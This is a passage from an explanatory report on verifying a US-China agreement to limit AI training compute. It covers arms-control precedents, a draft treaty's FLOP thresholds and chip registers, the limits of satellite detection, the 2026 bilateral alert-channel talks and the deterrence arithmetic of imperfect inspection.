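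The last row matters most because AI developers have been cutting the compute needed for a given capability about threefold each year, or faster. If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell at that rate, it would drop from 8 kilograms to 11 grams in six years, and inspectors would have to search every laboratory.

### What rivals have let inspectors see

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) supports its draft AI treaty with precedents from arms control. One is the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned most American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles and let inspectors visit sites that had produced them for 13 years after it took effect. Inspectors at the gates could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a missile and x-ray some of these vehicles, but they could not enter the factory.

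START I, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1991, limited long-range nuclear weapons. The two sides gave each other the coordinates of their strategic arms, made hundreds of inspections in the first few years, and shared almost all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights. Sharing a list of data centres would also give a rival a list of targets, but both governments once accepted that risk for their most important weapons.

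Nuclear safeguards rely heavily on cameras and seals. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors through an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories.

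These examples show what governments can accept, but not that the same methods would work for AI. An inspector can recognise a missile by sight, but according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an inspector standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools.

Past negotiators sometimes restricted only what they could verify. The 1963 test ban treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. Negotiators setting a compute limit in an AI treaty would also have to decide whether to restrict only what they could verify.

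### A ban above 10^24 operations

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Their proposed treaty would stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. They set its training limits low because nobody knows how much training is dangerous.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
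| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, with approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of older models above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

For the middle group, the developer would hand over its code and data for review before it started, and could use only training methods on an approved list. The inspectors could not take any data away. An international technical body could request copies of the model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. The body could also make exceptions, such as for medicine or self-driving cars.

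The draft closes a loophole that made it hard for outsiders to estimate Anthropic's compute. A developer would have to count its actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so it could not lower its total by changing the number format.

#### Why 16 chips

Any connected set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Countries would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would still count as working until officials had certified its destruction, since otherwise a government could report working chips as broken and keep them.

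Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips to match the limits on training. With 8-bit arithmetic and half the chips' peak speed, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. At the slower speed assumed earlier, they would need about 18 days and five years respectively. Someone could therefore do a small run in secret, but a prohibited run would take years. A developer could try to join 20 such groups, but the draft forbids this and makes it harder by limiting the memory and connection speed of unmonitored chips.

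Finding every cluster above 16 chips would be difficult. Like Koopmanschap and Barten, Scher and colleagues expect small sites to be much harder to find than large ones. They would rely on each country's own authorities to find the small sites, because those authorities can demand reports, go through sales records and question the technicians who build data centres.

That could work well against a company that disobeys its government, but not against a government that is cheating, because the police would be looking for clusters that their own leaders had hidden. Scher and colleagues accept that registration may not give enough assurance in this case, so they add foreign intelligence and "challenge inspections", which another country can request at a suspicious site.

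#### Limits on research

The draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, so without research limits, inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumer computers. They doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. The rest of the plan relies much more on counting things such as chips, which inspectors can find if they go missing. A better training method is harder to detect because a researcher can work it out on paper. The plan's reliance on these checks is an admission that compute limits would not hold for long on their own.

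### How the limit decides which checks can work

Other proposals would set the limit at 10^27 operations, a thousand times higher. The table compares both limits with the 10^26 threshold in American state laws, assuming the same chip speed used throughout and 1 kilowatt per chip.

| Limit | H100s for a 90-day run | Power | Time for a hidden site with 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | about 320 | 0.3 MW | 3 days |
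| 10^26 | about 32,000 | 32 MW | 290 days |
| 10^27 | about 320,000 | 320 MW | 8 years |

Satellites can reliably find sites down to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, so they could provide much of the checking needed to enforce a limit of 10^27. They would help very little with a limit of 10^24, because a site they had missed could exceed it in about three days. A treaty with the lower limit therefore needs a nearly complete register of chips. The 660,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers may have brought into China would be enough for two clusters of the size in the table's last row, or about 2,000 of the size in the first.

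Even with the higher limit, inspectors would have to look inside known sites, because Colossus 2 could perform 10^27 operations in about 20 days using chips that normally serve customers. But such a run would occupy a large share of the site, so sampling a few hundred chips, rerunning parts of the declared work or monitoring power use should have a good chance of exposing it.

The 10^27 limit would permit almost everything developers now do. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than a tenth of that compute. The limit would also weaken as training methods improve. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a site with 10,000 H100s could by late 2028 match the result of a 10^27 training run today in about 80 days.

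So a high limit is easy to verify but prevents little, and lowering it could prevent a great deal but would mean relying on the weakest checks. A low limit also gives a Verifier some margin for error. If a model trained with 10^24 operations is still well short of dangerous, as Scher and colleagues intended, the Verifier can miss the start of a violation and still catch it before it does harm. Better training methods have been shrinking that margin since 2025.

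### What the United States and China have agreed

Officials in Washington and Beijing are discussing something much more modest. Their talks date from President Trump's meeting with President Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* reports that China announced the talks as a formal result of the summit, while the United States at first issued no matching statement.

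In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's Vice-Premier, He Lifeng, met in New York. Their teams proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and by 26 September the two governments had agreed to set up the alert system (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

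Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before companies deploy them and how to keep them under human oversight. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, suggests copying the structure of existing military talks between the two countries and reviewing each incident afterwards.

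An alert channel can be useful without verification, because a government that receives a warning can act on it. But the government can learn little from silence, since the other side may have had no incident or may have decided not to report one.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails", and that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports shortly before the meeting. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips and export controls remained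 unresolved.

Bessent added the next day that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This extends a November 2024 agreement on AI in the command of nuclear weapons. Counting chips would not help verify the new agreement, because the same hardware can run a weapon with or without a person in charge.

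As reported, none of these commitments limits compute or opens a data centre to foreign inspectors. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends a similarly cautious approach, in which the two countries work on safety in parallel and share selected information about new threats and ways to detect dangerous capabilities.

#### Amodei's two essays

Anthropic's chief executive also treats an agreement with China as the hardest part of his plan to slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps: companies admit outside evaluators, then companies in democratic countries coordinate, and finally democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Amodei calls admitting evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and says governments must take the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously.

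His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, puts more weight on competition. He supports working with China on safety and welcomes the alert channel, but wants the United States to keep its export controls. He thinks a pause in AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Evaluators with an employee's access can check an American company because it has invited them in and American courts and journalists can hold it to its promises. China seems unlikely to give Americans the same access to Huawei or DeepSeek, or the United States to admit Chinese evaluators to Anthropic. Verification between the two countries would probably have to rely more on chips, meters and sealed equipment, which reveal less about each side to the other. Export controls may make China less willing to accept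 even that. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American chip controls partly to the idea of compute governance, so a Chinese official could reasonably suspect that a register of chips would serve the same purpose as the controls.

#### The Safe AI Forum study

Researchers from the US and China are nevertheless working on the problem together. On 24 November, the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that organises international discussions of AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* by Shih, Song and 10 colleagues (2026). The paper draws on past cooperation between the two countries and starts with how to turn a general aim into a concrete claim that someone can check. "Nobody used this cluster for a training run above 10^24 operations" could be such a claim, unlike "this model is safe".

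Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Of the methods described earlier, inspectors would fit under oversight, cryptographic evidence under proof, and sensors or secure chips under infrastructure. The methods are at different stages of development. Shih and colleagues conclude that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing and contact with officials and companies. They also consider how the two countries could develop equipment that both trust, since neither would accept a sealed box that only the other had designed.

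*Verification for International AI Governance* does not promise a working system, but it found that states could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions. That effort has hardly begun. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system for rival states that engineers could add to existing data centres, but it is a working draft, and Cankaya asks experts to point out its mistakes.

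### Military and commercial secrets

Governments would be most reluctant to show inspectors the most important clusters, such as those used by their armed forces and intelligence agencies. Companies would worry about revealing their training methods. At sensitive sites, Scher and colleagues would use more automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less access, much as the INF Treaty kept inspectors at facility gates.

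An article in Lawfare explains how cryptographic proofs that keep the underlying data private may reduce the problem further. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar argument in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, so the idea has support in both countries. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says this is already possible on a limited scale for computations that are not very sensitive. For highly sensitive ones, governments would first have to invest heavily in data-centre security.

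Such proofs cover only declared computations. To rule out undeclared clusters, someone still has to search for buildings and account for chips, and this search reveals where military sites are.

### Unequal chip stocks

China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, even when smuggled chips are included. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get China to accept a deal that binds both sides.

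How unfair an agreement would be depends on what it limits. Suppose the United States has ten times as much compute as China and both promise to use at most 15 per cent of it to make models more capable. The United States could still do ten times as much of this research. A limit of 10^24 operations per training run would treat the two countries more equally, because neither could use extra chips to train a larger model. The United States could still serve more customers, and could train a large model sooner if the agreement collapsed.

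The draft treaty could reduce the second advantage, since it lets its governing council limit how many new chips the world makes each year. It would also require the United States to give up its technological lead, which Scher and colleagues list as a drawback.

### Late detection and the response to a breach

A violation could be over before anyone noticed it. The IAEA aims to detect within about a month any diversion of plutonium that is ready for use in a weapon, but Colossus 2 could complete a run of 10^27 operations in less time. A register that countries update every 90 days would be far too slow for large sites, so the draft treaty requires continuous monitoring there. Hidden sites are smaller and take longer to complete the same run, which gives whistleblowers and intelligence agencies more time to expose them.

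It is also unclear what would happen once someone detected a breach. Under the draft treaty, countries would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project by other means. However, the treaty's governing council, which initially consists of the United States and China, approves challenge inspections by consensus. Read on its own, the article containing this rule would let either country block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it. Even so, no government requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

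#### Deterrence with imperfect checks

A Verifier doesn't have to catch every violation to discourage cheating. Suppose a government gains *G* if it cheats successfully and loses *L* if it is caught in time, which happens with probability *p*. Cheating is then a bad bet if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*

With a 30 per cent chance of being caught, the loss has to be about 2.3 times the gain. With an 83 per cent chance, the combined figure for five such methods in the earlier example, a loss of about a fifth of the gain would be enough. But if detection comes too late to stop the project, the government keeps its gain even if it is caught. The loss then has to be 3.3 times the gain at 30 per cent and 1.2 times at 83 per cent.

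Wagman (2026) similarly argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work without trust if both sides agreed on warning signs in advance and had brakes they could enforce. Agreeing in advance would also settle the response before a crisis, while neither side knows which of them will be accused.

Deterrence works best when the possible gain is ordinary, such as a better commercial model. A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting military dominance might accept almost any sanction. Scher and colleagues therefore want chips gathered in known places, where other countries could disable them. The prospect of a failed project may deter a government that no penalty would, but other countries could disable only the clusters they had found.
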